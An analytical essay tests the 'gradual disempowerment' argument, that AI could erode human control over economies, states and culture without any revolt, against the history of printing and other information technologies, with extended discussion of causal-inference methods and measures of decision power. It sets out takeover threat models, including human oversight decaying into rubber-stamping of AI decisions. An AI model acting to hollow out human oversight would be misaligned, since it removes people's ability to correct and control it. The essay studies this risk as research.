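# Testing gradual disempowerment arguments against the measured history of information technologies

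## What gradual disempowerment claims, and why people answer it with history

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose control of their civilisation to artificial intelligence (AI) without any revolt by machines. As AI systems replace people step by step in work, administration, art and companionship, people would lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture, and would not get it back. Most discussion of AI risk is instead about deliberate misuse, such as a cyberattack or a new bioweapon, or about an AI system with its own goals suddenly seizing power.

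The standard statement is *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which Kulveit, Douglas and four colleagues (2025) argued that even slow and uncoordinated progress in AI carries a substantial risk of this outcome. The paper went online in January 2025, and a version followed the same year at ICML, a large machine learning conference. The phrase is slightly older. *Gradual AI Disempowerment* (Eisenpress, 2024) had already asked whether an AI takeover could happen gradually. It appeared on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

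General news coverage came in October 2026, with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*. A day later, Landymore (2026) relayed the story on the technology site Futurism in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*. The article quotes Jay Chooi, who heads a company that evaluates robots in the workplace, as putting gradual disempowerment "on the very top of my list". Landymore's examples are mostly of individuals, such as students who give their homework to ChatGPT and people mocked as "meat proxies" for letting an AI plan everything. Such habits may well matter, but the 2025 paper is about institutions, and its argument could hold even if nobody's thinking got any worse.

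### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a whole social system, such as an economy or a government, "aligned" if it broadly rewards and produces outcomes that people want.

1. People take part in large systems, such as governments and economies, which they influence and which in turn shape everyone's future. These systems are fairly well aligned at present, but not automatically or by nature.
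2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did, and so make the outcomes worse.
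5. The systems depend on one another, so misalignment in one aggravates misalignment in the rest. Economic power can buy influence over policy, for example, and the policy can then bring in more economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, people end up disempowered, which means unable to command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way. In the extreme they could not even keep themselves alive, and Kulveit and colleagues count that as an existential catastrophe.

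Competition drives the process. If a haulage firm's AI system plans routes and negotiates rates more cheaply than its forty dispatchers could, a rival that keeps its dispatchers has higher costs and loses contracts, so its owner automates too, or closes. Both owners want to stay in business, and neither wants people in general to lose their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers at every level to face this pressure, and those who resist it to lose out to those who do not. They also expect companies that gain from the change to spend part of their new wealth on shaping policy and public opinion in its favour.

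In culture, suppose a music service fills its playlists with songs that one AI system composes and another selects to keep people listening. Musicians lose their income, and a song can reach millions without anyone in the music business liking it first. People still listen, but they play a much smaller part in making and choosing the music.

The paper's plainest example is the state. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government funded mostly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented. It might also have AI tools for influencing what citizens believe and do, which would make it harder for them to organise against the change.

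### Explicit control and the dependence premise

Voting, striking and choosing what to buy are forms of explicit control, in which people deliberately steer an institution. Institutions can also be aligned with people's interests without anyone intending it. An employer who needs skilled staff has to offer terms they will accept, and a ruler who needs soldiers has to worry about mutiny. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment. We can call the claim behind it the dependence premise, which is that institutions serve people largely because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation.

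The whole argument rests on this premise, because explicit control also comes partly from dependence. Workers whom nobody needs can't put pressure on an employer by striking, and consumers without wages have no spending to withdraw. Voting is a harder case, since a constitution gives people the vote whether or not they are useful. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work and still have a great deal of political influence. A defender of the premise can answer that pensioners live among workers, in states that still need those workers, and that nobody knows how long the vote would stay effective in a state that needed almost no one. Whether explicit control can outlast dependence is probably the most important disagreement between the two sides.

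An objection from the opposite direction is that plantation economies depended entirely on the labour of enslaved people and gave them no say. Dependence therefore cannot be enough to secure influence, and the premise is only plausible in a weaker form, in which dependence limits how badly an institution can treat people in general and for how long. The paper's treatment of history fits that weaker form. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that past societies seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide. They argue that even those societies ran on human effort, which left people some influence and meant that a system would eventually collapse if it failed to support basic human needs.

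### Power moving to a few people, and power moving to AI systems

Decision power is the ability to determine what an organisation, market or government does. It can move to fewer people (concentration) or to more people (dispersal), and in both cases people still hold it. If a dictator governs through an obedient AI bureaucracy, decision power is extremely concentrated, because one person has gained the power that nearly everyone else has lost.

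Kulveit and colleagues describe a different scenario, in which AI systems come to make the decisions and anyone who overruled them, such as a chief executive or a minister, would fall behind competitors. David Duvenaud, a co-author of their 2025 paper, is a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic. In an August 2025 interview with Wiblin, he argued that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully followed its operators' goals. He put the chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. This is a personal estimate, and there is no record of similar cases to check it against. His reasoning is easier to assess. Each operator gets what they ask for, but what they ask for depends on what their rivals are doing, which no operator can change alone. This is why Kulveit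 and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not sufficient. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

One outcome can lead to the other. A ruler who no longer needs clerks or soldiers can shut out almost everyone, and may later find the systems that replaced the clerks too complicated to overrule. But the two outcomes require different evidence. A printing press could not make decisions, so printing could only move decision power from some people to others.

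### The reply from history

Kulveit and colleagues raise one historical objection themselves, asking why we should expect worse this time when technological disruption has usually improved human welfare. The more common reply is that information technologies spread power. Priests, rulers and guilds have long owed part of their position to knowing things that others did not. Printing and its successors weakened these monopolies by making knowledge cheaper to copy and pass on. On this view, AI is another information technology, meaning a tool for storing, copying, sending or processing information, and should be expected to spread power as well because it gives anyone with a phone access to expert knowledge.

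People reasoned this way long before they worried about AI. In *The Information Age and the Printing Press*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Dewar (1998) used the press to forecast the effects of the internet. Dewar called the press the first true "one-to-many" medium and networked computers the first true "many-to-many" medium, with nothing comparable in between. If the press had transformed its age, computer networks could be expected to transform theirs.

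Dewar relied on the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein for the effects of the press. In her account, printing put many differing editions of the Bible into circulation, and scholars who compared them began to doubt that a single infallible text existed. Printing then allowed Martin Luther to spread a rival theology, in German as well as Latin, too widely for the Church to crush it as it had crushed earlier heresies. The Church had used the press enthusiastically and had intended none of this. Dewar also cited two RAND colleagues who extended the parallel to politics. Carl Builder thought that information technologies could bring down the power of the nation-state, as the press had helped to do to the Church. Christopher Kedzie thought that governments that suppressed the new technologies to protect their monopoly on power would lose economic growth. He also thought that the Soviet Union had let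 the technologies in for the sake of its economy and found that they helped democracy to emerge.

Dewar called the paper "speculation of the highest order", the product of four weeks' work. Nearly all of its detailed parallels concern how people preserve, search, own and learn knowledge, and it does not study who makes decisions. Easier access to knowledge can break one monopoly and leave decision power just as concentrated somewhere else. There is a hint of this in Dewar's own account, where the upheavals that weakened the Church also arguably helped the European nation-states rise to world power. Korean printers had metal type in the thirteenth century, well before Gutenberg, but no comparable upheaval followed there. Even in Europe, the important effects took more than a hundred years to become clear, so anyone who takes the parallel seriously should not expect to learn much from the first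 few years of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues can accept all the facts about printing and still reject the conclusion. Earlier tools changed what people did, but economies, states and cultures still depended on people. A press was useless without authors, printers and readers, and a prince still had to tax and recruit subjects who could now read scripture themselves. If power spread in those centuries, it spread among people who were still needed. AI could make people unnecessary, and the history of earlier tools, none of which did that, is a poor guide to that possibility.

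This is a good answer to a careless analogy. But Kulveit and colleagues write that the importance of implicit alignment is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence", and if that is true, history can neither refute nor support the dependence premise. The remedy is to look for partial cases, in which a particular group became less necessary and either kept or lost its influence, and to work out beforehand which of the six claims past technologies can test.

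### Telling cause from coincidence

Any such test has to show that a technology caused a change in power, and a correlation isn't enough to show that. Dewar observed that "those countries that regulated the printing press least gained the most", and took this as a powerful argument for leaving the internet largely unregulated. But Dewar also noted that the Protestant countries where printers could safely publish science had weaker central governments, which may have helped trade and learning in ways unrelated to printing. Success may also have led to lighter regulation, since a rich and confident government has less reason to fear printers.

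Economists use three main research designs to get around this problem. As an example, suppose some towns in a province open a public reading room, and we want to know whether reading rooms make local politics more competitive. We measure competition by the share of council seats with more than one candidate.

A natural experiment is an event that gives some places a technology for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied. Suppose crews load the books for all the reading rooms onto two barges without regard to destination, and one barge sinks. The towns left without books are then a random group. If contested seats later become more common in the towns that got their books than in the towns that didn't, the books are probably the reason.

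Difference-in-differences compares the change in places that got the technology with the change in places that did not. If the share of seats that are contested rises from 30% to 50% in towns with a reading room, and from 20% to 30% in towns without one, the estimated effect is (50 − 30) − (30 − 20) = 10 percentage points. Fixed differences between the two groups cancel out, but the method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount if no reading room had opened.

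An instrumental variable is a factor that affects the outcome only through the technology. Suppose 60% of towns near a paper mill open a reading room, compared with 20% of towns far from a mill, and 34% of seats are contested near mills, compared with 30% far from them. Being near a mill raises the share of towns with a reading room by 40 points and the share of contested seats by 4 points, so the implied effect of a reading room on contested seats is 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points.

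Each design replaces the naive comparison with an assumption that the data can make more or less believable but cannot prove. If the mills also pay good wages, and well-paid people are more willing to stand for office, the last calculation attributes an effect of the wages to the reading rooms. The designs also all compare places with one another, so they miss any effect that reaches every place at once. If the reading rooms gave rise to a newspaper that changed politics in every town of the province, including those with no reading room, the estimate would leave out that part of the effect. This limitation matters here because gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would be global.

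## Which parts of the argument past technologies can test

These research designs are useful only if the claim that "people will lose influence" is specific enough for data to contradict. Four narrower predictions appear in arguments about gradual disempowerment, and people often conflate them.

- (a) Powerful information tools concentrate decision power in general.
- (b) They do so when they make people less necessary.
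- (c) A change in one system (the economy, the state or culture) reinforces changes in the others.
- (d) Societies fail to correct the drift.

Predictions (b), (c) and (d) take the arguments about AI that Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, and apply them to earlier technologies. People who bring up the printing press usually have prediction (a) in mind.

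### What would count for and against each prediction

Prediction (a) would gain support if, for one technology after another, places that adopted early ended up with fewer people making the decisions than similar places that adopted late. It would fail if power dispersed as often as it concentrated. There is some reason to doubt the prediction even before looking at the data. *AI is (not) the new* (Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton, 2026) distinguishes structural consequences, which follow from how a technology works, from contingent ones, which depend on institutions and people's choices. The press's ability to produce thousands of identical copies was structural. The split in the Catholic Church was contingent, because it also required translators working in everyday languages and princes willing to protect the reformers. If shifts in power are usually contingent, the same technology can concentrate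 power in one country and disperse it in another.

To test (b), we need a group whose work lost its value for reasons unrelated to the group's political strength. Suppose a port installs cranes on its north quay because the ground there can bear them, and goes on hiring hundreds of dockers on the south quay. The dockers of each quay elect members to the board that sets the port's rules. If, ten years later, the north-quay members can no longer get anything through the board and the south-quay members still can, that supports (b). If both do equally well, that counts against (b), though not decisively, because the north-quay dockers have friends and relatives on the south quay whom the port still needs. A group that kept its influence for generations without such allies would be stronger evidence against (b). If the owners had instead chosen the north quay because its union was already weak,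 we would mistake an old weakness for an effect of the cranes.

Prediction (c) would gain support if a technology enriched some group, the group then obtained favourable laws, and those laws made it richer than the technology alone would have done. It would lose support if legislatures typically responded to new wealth by taxing it or breaking up the companies that held it. Reinforcement can also work in people's favour. For example, cheaper books might produce more readers, who demand a say in government and then vote for more schools. Evidence of this would support the mechanism in (c) but give no reason to expect disempowerment.

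Testing prediction (d) requires a long record, because Kulveit and colleagues describe the loss of influence as "effectively irreversible". Cases in which people noticed they had lost influence, objected, and still had not recovered it decades later would support the prediction. It would be weakened if people had regained their influence through elections, courts, unions or new laws while the technology stayed in use. A society that recovers only by giving up the technology is a doubtful counterexample, because competition may soon force it to adopt the technology again.

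### How much dispersal by printing should change anyone's mind

The gradual disempowerment argument needs (b), (c) and (d). Without (b), AI could take over people's work and leave their influence intact. Without (c), people who lost economic influence could use the state to regain it, for example by taxing AI companies. If (d) is wrong, the loss is temporary. The argument does not need (a), since no information tool before AI made people in general unnecessary.

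Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, lets us put rough sizes on this. Let G stand for the argument being right, and D for the finding that printing dispersed decision power. Then

P(G given D) = P(D given G) × P(G) ÷ [P(D given G) × P(G) + P(D given not-G) × P(not-G)]

Here P(G) is how strongly someone believes the argument before seeing the evidence, and P(D given G) is how likely the finding would be if the argument were right. All the numbers below are illustrative assumptions.

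Take someone who starts at 20%. Suppose dispersal by printing was 60% likely if the argument is right and 70% likely if it is wrong. The two figures are close because the argument implies very little about printing. The small gap allows for the possibility that a world in which institutions readily slip out of people's hands is also one where powerful groups capture new tools a little more often. The new belief is

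(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.12 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 18%.

Now suppose the argument had implied (a), so that dispersal was only 20% likely if it was right. The same finding then gives

(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.04 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 7%.

On the first set of assumptions, it would take about eight independent findings of dispersal to bring belief down to 7%. Printing, newspapers and the internet aren't fully independent cases, because people remained necessary to the economy and the state throughout. Each further example therefore adds less evidence than the one before.

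One good case that tests (b) would change belief in the argument more than several more histories of the press would. Suppose a group keeps its influence after its work loses value, and that this outcome was 30% likely if the argument is right and 70% likely if it is wrong. Belief in the argument would then fall from 20% to about 10%. If the group loses its influence instead, the likelihoods are 70% and 30%, and belief would rise from 20% to about 37%.

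Some people worry about gradual disempowerment because they think information technology has always helped the rich turn money into influence. They are relying on something close to (a), so evidence of dispersal should lower their confidence by much more than two percentage points.

### Whether anything could count against it

Five centuries of printing count against two of the argument's points without refuting it, so the argument may look impossible to refute. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, has partly conceded this. In the interview with Wilbin, Duvenaud called claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" very vague and very hard to pin down, because testing them means defining what a group wants and working out what would otherwise have happened. Duvenaud also expects the early stages to be pleasant, with cheaper goods and services and politicians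 whose AI advisers might help them represent voters better. If so, a few good years wouldn't refute the argument either, which makes it even harder to test.

Still, several observations would count against it:

- A group whose work had lost its value kept its say for generations, without relying on allies whose work others still needed.
- States that live on oil revenue, and so depend less on taxpayers, gave citizens as much say as otherwise similar states that live on taxes.
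- Firms and governments that kept people in charge of decisions held their own for many years against rivals that handed the decisions to AI.
- People who lost economic ground to AI won it back through politics, and kept it.

Historians and economists can look for the first two now. The third and fourth have to wait for more experience with AI, but they could be observed. A defender of the argument who saw all four and didn't change their mind would deserve the complaint.

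The list leaves out the amount of AI in use because, as the short online post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out, people who use AI to write all their code have not necessarily lost any power that matters. The post suggests checking whether human overseers are rubber-stamping AI decisions by sending them some that they ought to flag and counting how many they miss. Official titles are also a poor guide to how much power an AI system has. Albania has appointed an AI system called Diella, built with Microsoft on top of OpenAI's models, as a government minister. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, written by a co-author of the 2025 paper, includes the appointment in its collection of warning signs and "glimmers of hope". Whether the appointment is a warning sign depends on what Diella can decide without an official's agreement.

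American welfare offices provide a more useful observation. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes a ratchet, in which AI systems drift in one direction and reversing the drift is harder than letting it continue. The drift affected what the systems were for, how people could appeal and how rules were codified. In established systems, however, human oversight and the distribution of harm from errors stayed stable, and both blocked further drift. This is modest evidence against (d). It would be stronger if someone had run the rubber-stamping check on those overseers, since oversight can formally remain in place after it has stopped changing decisions.

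Work on better measures has begun. Deger Turan, who co-wrote the 2025 paper and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, is helping build a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud told Wiblin about another project, which trains a language model only on text written up to 1930 and checks how much probability it assigns to real headlines from 1940. If a method of questioning the model works for 1940, researchers can use it to ask a current model about 2035. This would test the forecasting method directly and the argument only indirectly, but it could replace crude measures such as the employment rate with questions closer to what people care about.

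### Whether people would fight back

In August 2026, Jedlička (2026) directly challenged prediction (d) in *Why do we need social singularity?* Jedlička objects that the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues, and a similar one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, include only positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, and omit negative feedback, which slows or reverses a change. Jedlička argues that people would notice what was happening to them, argue about what it meant, and organise. Their opponents would then organise against them, which sociologists call countermobilisation. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, facing "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their work or autonomy to it.

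The historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots, in which farm labourers attacked threshing machines from 1830. Jedlička grants that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. But the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise, and Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that any loss of influence would be the same everywhere, because the European Union, China and the United States have different institutions.

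The charge that the feedback is exclusively positive is slightly overstated. Kulveit and colleagues consider that people might use the state and culture to protect their place in the economy, though they expect corporate influence to defeat the attempt. Resistance mostly fails in their account, and Jedlička is right that they say very little about open conflict. They largely assume that a state with AI-equipped security forces could hold off a revolution.

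Duvenaud gives a better reply in his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He predicts that many citizens without work would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to give them more would be their only way of getting ahead. Governments can put up with protest today, he says, because most people have jobs and can't block roads all day. If 30% or 40% of people had that much free time, a state that let them all protest as effectively as they can now would collapse, so it would restrict them. It would also have one less reason to let people move about freely, because it would no longer need them to get to work. Governments that restricted civil liberties early might then have an advantage over those that did not.

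On this account, protest is one of the steps by which people lose their freedom. Duvenaud's interviewer noticed the tension in saying that people would lose political power because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud accepted the description. The argument is weakest where it assumes that the government would restrict freedom rather than make concessions. If a third of the electorate had time to protest, they would also have a third of the votes, and democratic governments have often met mass discontent with concessions. Duvenaud answers that politicians would promise to protect jobs and then find that competition left them no workable way to slow automation. That may be true of automation, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't offer money, or more say in how the state distributes it.

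Jedlička concedes that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, delay change for decades or even settle a society's course permanently. He also warns of survivorship bias: societies have often escaped traps created by technology, but the people who take comfort from this live in the societies that escaped. Both sides expect conflict, but they disagree about whether people can win it when nobody needs their work.

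Examples of successful protest do not settle this by themselves. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) cites the Dutch campaign against SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, as an example of how organised movements can bring automated decisions back under democratic scrutiny, and adds that the state often resists such movements. A Dutch court stopped SyRI in 2020. But the Netherlands still depended on its citizens' work and taxes at the time, just as Hollywood still needed writers when they went on strike, so Kulveit and colleagues would also expect both victories.

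It would help to compare movements whose members could withhold something valuable, such as skilled labour or military service, with movements whose members could not. If the second group won lasting influence about as often as the first, Jedlička's case would be much stronger, and both (b) and (d) would be doubtful. If almost all lasting gains went to people who could still withhold something, that would support Kulveit and colleagues. It would also help to study how governments behave during mass unemployment, since Duvenaud predicts in his reply that they restrict protest more as unemployment rises, beyond what the amount of unrest would explain. In either case, the researcher should start with a list of groups that lost their economic role, because a list of famous revolts is most likely to miss the groups that lost quietly.

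## Choosing a measure of decision power and avoiding false results

A researcher needs a measure of influence to find out whether a group kept it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can still follow it. They acknowledge that many social systems have no external reference point to measure against. They also ask for historical analysis of earlier technological transitions, but AI made no decisions in those, so researchers studying printing or the telegraph need other measures.

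### The right to decide and control over the decision

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, called the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their company's board. The board may be dominated by top executives, who often rubber-stamp the divisions' proposals.

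In their model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. The superior learns what the projects would yield with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed superior picks her own favourite. An uninformed superior might choose a disastrous project, so she accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests partly overlap. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − E) × e.

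Suppose a minister is well informed about 60% of the files on her desk, and a provincial governor is well informed about half of any set of them. The minister settles her 60%, and the governor settles half of the other 40%, or 20% of the total. Nothing happens on the remaining 20%, because neither knows enough to act. If the ministry's workload then grows until the minister is informed about only 20% of the files, the governor settles half of the other 80%, or 40% of the total. The governor's real authority has doubled without any change in the law. In the model it would grow even more, because a governor who expects to be overruled less often has more reason to investigate.

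Information technology can change both probabilities. A telegraph line that keeps the minister informed raises E, and a cheap manual on the governor's desk raises e. Either can shift real authority without changing any charter or statute, so a study that looked only at laws would miss the shift. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which people keep formal authority but permanently lose both effective influence and any realistic way to regain it.

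### What the available measures miss

Historians can rarely observe who really settled a question, so they count things that tend to go with decision power.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| City laws and guild privileges | Who may sit on a council, hold a court or practise a trade | Whether anyone enforces the rule |
| Activity of parliaments | How often a ruler has to deal with an assembly | Whom the assembly speaks for, and whether it ever refuses |
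| Turnout | How many people vote | Whether the vote can change anything |
| Who receives public spending | Which groups a government chooses to pay | Whether those groups had any say in it |
| Protest | How many people object openly | People too powerful to need protest, or too frightened to try it |
| Spending limits of plant managers | How much a manager can spend without asking head office | How often head office approves larger requests unread |
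| Location of officials | Where the state's staff work | Whether they decide or carry out orders |

How well parliamentary activity measures decision power depends on whose power is in question. Van Zanden, Buringh and Bosker, in *The Rise and Decline of European Parliaments*, measured how active parliaments were from the Middle Ages onwards. In the early modern period, parliaments lost influence in southern and central Europe and gained it in the Netherlands and Britain. Because an active parliament limits a ruler, this is good evidence about how far kings could act alone, but much weaker evidence about the power of ordinary people. If a chamber of landowners blocks a king's tax and then passes a law against poaching, decision power has spread from one man to a few hundred, but the peasants have no more of it than before.

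Turnout and protest are hard to interpret without knowing the setting. The Soviet Union reported turnout above 99% in elections with one candidate on the ballot. A fall in protest may mean that people got what they wanted or that the police became more effective. Spending is a better measure in one respect, because it records what a government did. But a government may pay a group because it fears the group, needs its votes, or feels sorry for its members, and only the first two reasons imply that the group has power.

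A plant manager's spending limit is closer to a measure of formal authority than of real authority, because head office grants it. A manager with a low limit has more real authority than the limit suggests if head office approves every request. The share of proposals that head office rejects or changes would be a better measure, although a cautious manager may propose only what is sure to pass.

The list leaves out economic growth, which people often cite as evidence that a technology was good for ordinary people. Growth measures how much a society produces, and people can get richer without gaining any more say in decisions. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues similarly that mathematical measures of power should capture a person's influence over outcomes, not their luck. It criticises a measure called POWER, which averages the best results someone could achieve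 across many possible goals, because a person who receives large rewards whatever they do would score highly despite having no control.

Growth is a poor proxy for shared decision power. Van Zanden and colleagues found that active parliaments helped cities grow from the sixteenth century onwards. But even if shared power causes growth, so do better ploughs and new trade routes, so growth alone can't show that power was shared. Nor can it help decide between the two sides here, since people who fear gradual disempowerment also expect AI to make societies richer at first.

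State strength is no better as a proxy for decision power. In *Fiscal Capacity and Executive Constraints in Early Modern Europe*, Henriques, Karaman and Palma (2025) built separate indices of a state's ability to raise revenue and of the limits on its rulers. They found strong states under unconstrained rulers and weak states under constrained ones. England was unusual in having both a strong state and a constrained government.

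### When two measures disagree

Suppose a state makes 100 decisions a year, 70 in its towns and 30 in the capital. After a new technology arrives, it makes 200, half in the towns and half in the capital. The number of local decisions has risen by 30, but the local share has fallen from 70% to 50%. Researchers using the same records could report dispersal if they measured the number of local decisions, or concentration if they measured the local share.

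Neither figure shows which decisions the towns kept, lost or gained. They may have kept all 70 of their old decisions and gained 30 new ones, while the capital took up 70 matters that nobody had decided before. Or the capital may have taken over the ten decisions that set local taxes, while the towns gained forty about street lamps and market days. The towns would still make 100 decisions (70 − 10 + 40), but most townspeople would say they had lost power.

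The best remedy is to track who now makes the original 70 decisions and report the new ones separately. The share still matters when new decisions limit old ones. For example, a town that may still decide what to build has lost some control if the capital now issues a building code.

The choice of measure often changes published results. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents re-estimate the main results of 324 finance and accounting papers that reuse 13 natural experiments. The agents tried many combinations of defensible choices about data, controls and method. Among the papers where any choice made a difference, the definition of the outcome was the most influential choice in 21%, more often than any other. The problem is probably worse in studies of decision power, because decision power is harder to define than most financial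 outcomes.

### How a study can find an effect that isn't there

Places that adopt a technology early may already be changing. In the earlier example, reading rooms seemed to raise the share of contested council seats by 10 points. Suppose that in the previous decade the share had also risen by 10 points in towns that later opened reading rooms, but had not changed in the others. The gap between the two groups was already growing by 10 points a decade, so the reading rooms may have had no effect. Careful researchers report data from the years before adoption, when the two groups should follow parallel trends. If the trends aren't parallel, researchers look for an instrumental variable, such as a city's distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg set up his press.

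#### Neighbours that are not independent

Researchers usually call a result significant if its t statistic is above about 2, because chance produces one that large only about 5% of the time when observations are independent. The t statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance alone would typically push the estimate. In nearly every study that compares towns or regions, the observations are not independent. Neighbouring towns share soil, dialect, rulers and trade, so a hundred of them contain much less information than a hundred unrelated towns.

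Persistence studies link present-day outcomes to events in the same places centuries ago. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, the economist Morgan Kelly examined 27 of them and argued that their very high t statistics might arise because neighbouring places resemble one another. In *Understanding Persistence*, a follow-up on 25 studies, Kelly found that effects typically fell by more than half after basic checks for geographical trends.

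A later paper with the same title as the first, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* by Conley and Kelly (2024), demonstrates the problem with simulations. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each a "historical" value and a "modern" value. Each value varied smoothly across the map, but the two were unrelated. Without any correction for location, 38% of the simulations gave a t statistic above 2, and 8% gave one above 4. Averages of these data were about twenty times more variable than averages of independent data, so the 250 towns gave about as much information about an average as a dozen independent towns would.

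Conley and Kelly then re-estimated a leading result from each of 30 persistence studies. They added a flexible surface in latitude and longitude to absorb broad trends, and grouped the places into a few large regions, usually four, so that similar neighbours no longer counted as separate evidence. Only 2 of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level. In Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann's work on Protestantism and literacy in 452 Prussian counties, the estimated effect shrank by only about a sixth but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

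Defenders of persistence research, including the economist Hans-Joachim Voth, objected that Kelly's first paper tested the simplest regression in each study and ignored that study's controls for geography. The objection was reasonable, but Conley and Kelly included the full set of controls and still found that few results held. A better defence is that a test based on four regions will miss many real effects. Conley and Kelly accept that an insignificant result doesn't rule out an effect, and conclude that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

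The two sides have also moved closer on method. Müller and Watson (2024) showed in *Spatial Unit Roots and Spurious Regression* that very strong resemblance between neighbouring places produces false results even after the standard corrections, and they developed tests for such resemblance. Voth and Sascha Becker, whose Prussian result had not held up, then co-wrote a practical guide to those tests, *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (Becker, Boll and Voth, 2025).

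None of the 30 studies is about printing or the media, so Conley and Kelly's findings do not refute any particular claim about the press. But the problem extends beyond persistence studies. DellaVigna, Imbens and colleagues (2025), in *Using Multiple Outcomes to Adjust Standard Errors for Spatial Correlation*, found that 48% of the observational papers published in five leading economics journals in 2023 used data on locations. In a simulation based on American counties, uncorrected standard errors averaged half their true size. Grouping counties by state barely helped, because distance is only part of what makes places alike. A thinly populated Californian farming county, for example, resembles parts of North Dakota more than it resembles Californian cities. A study of printing towns therefore has to allow for similarities among distant ports as well as among neighbouring towns.

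#### Gains that come from somewhere else

Suppose two towns each send ten members to a provincial assembly. One gets a printing press, uses pamphlets to persuade the province to redraw the seats, and ends up with twelve members to the other's eight. Comparing the two towns gives an effect of four seats, but the printing town gained only two, both from its neighbour, and the assembly still has twenty. Losses near the places that gained are a sign of such a transfer. It helps to compare adopters with distant towns as well as near ones, and to add up the total for the whole province.

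Even a real gain in the towns that adopted a technology may be a poor guide to its effect on the whole society. Suppose cheap printing lets a king send the same detailed tax code everywhere, which cuts the share of decisions made locally by 10 percentage points in every town. Towns with their own press use it to argue back and recover 4 points. A study comparing towns with and without a press would correctly find an effect of +4 points, but it would miss the 10-point shift to the king because that happened in both groups. If half the towns have a press, the average town has lost 8 points.

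Instrumental variables narrow the answer further, to the places whose adoption depended on the instrument. The average effect in those places is called the "local average treatment effect", or LATE. *LATE for History* (Bisin and Moro, 2021) examines this issue for persistence studies. In the earlier example of paper mills and reading rooms, if no town was put off by having a mill nearby, the estimate covers only the 40% of towns that would open a reading room only if a mill were nearby. It leaves out towns that would have opened one anyway, where reading may have mattered most.

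To learn about a whole society, we have to compare countries or follow one country over time. This evidence is always less certain than a comparison of towns, because there are few countries and much else changes over a century, but it is closer to what the gradual disempowerment argument is about.

#### Results that journals leave out

If researchers test twenty unrelated outcomes of a technology that has no effect on any of them, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A journal that publishes only the significant result will mislead its readers, even though nobody has cheated. The problem is worse in historical research because Europe adopted printing only once, and many researchers use that same episode to study different outcomes.

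The evidence on how much this distorts published work is mixed. On average, 68% of the alternative versions that Gao and Xiao ran kept the published direction, but only 25% both kept it and were significant at the 10% level. Results also held up somewhat less well when more papers had already used the same experiment, although the most heavily reused experiments did no worse overall. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* by Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026) is much more reassuring. It found that 72% of significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction when other researchers reanalysed them, and that the typical effect was almost exactly as large as the original.

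Some of the gap comes from differences in the papers and their data. The 110 articles that Brodeur and colleagues checked appeared in leading journals, whereas Gao and Xiao's agents had to rebuild the data for most papers and sometimes used substitutes. Results also held less often as the number of changes to the analysis grew. Among the results that the agents reproduced, the paper's own analysis held in 81% of cases, analyses with one change in 64%, and analyses with three or more changes in 47%. Readers can therefore place some trust in a single published estimate, but much less in a result that holds under only one definition of power.

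#### Stopping too early

Institutions often change much more slowly than technology. If a city renews its charter every fifty years, a study that ends twenty years after the first press arrives may find no effect on the charter because nobody has had a chance to rewrite it. Turnout can respond at the next election, while the parliaments that van Zanden and colleagues studied still seemed to improve the quality of democracy in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. A short study can also mistake a temporary shift for a lasting one, which matters for prediction (d), that societies fail to correct the drift. Longer studies take in more wars, plagues and reforms that might explain the result. Showing the effect at several dates helps readers see whether it grows, fades or appears too late for the technology to have plausibly caused it.

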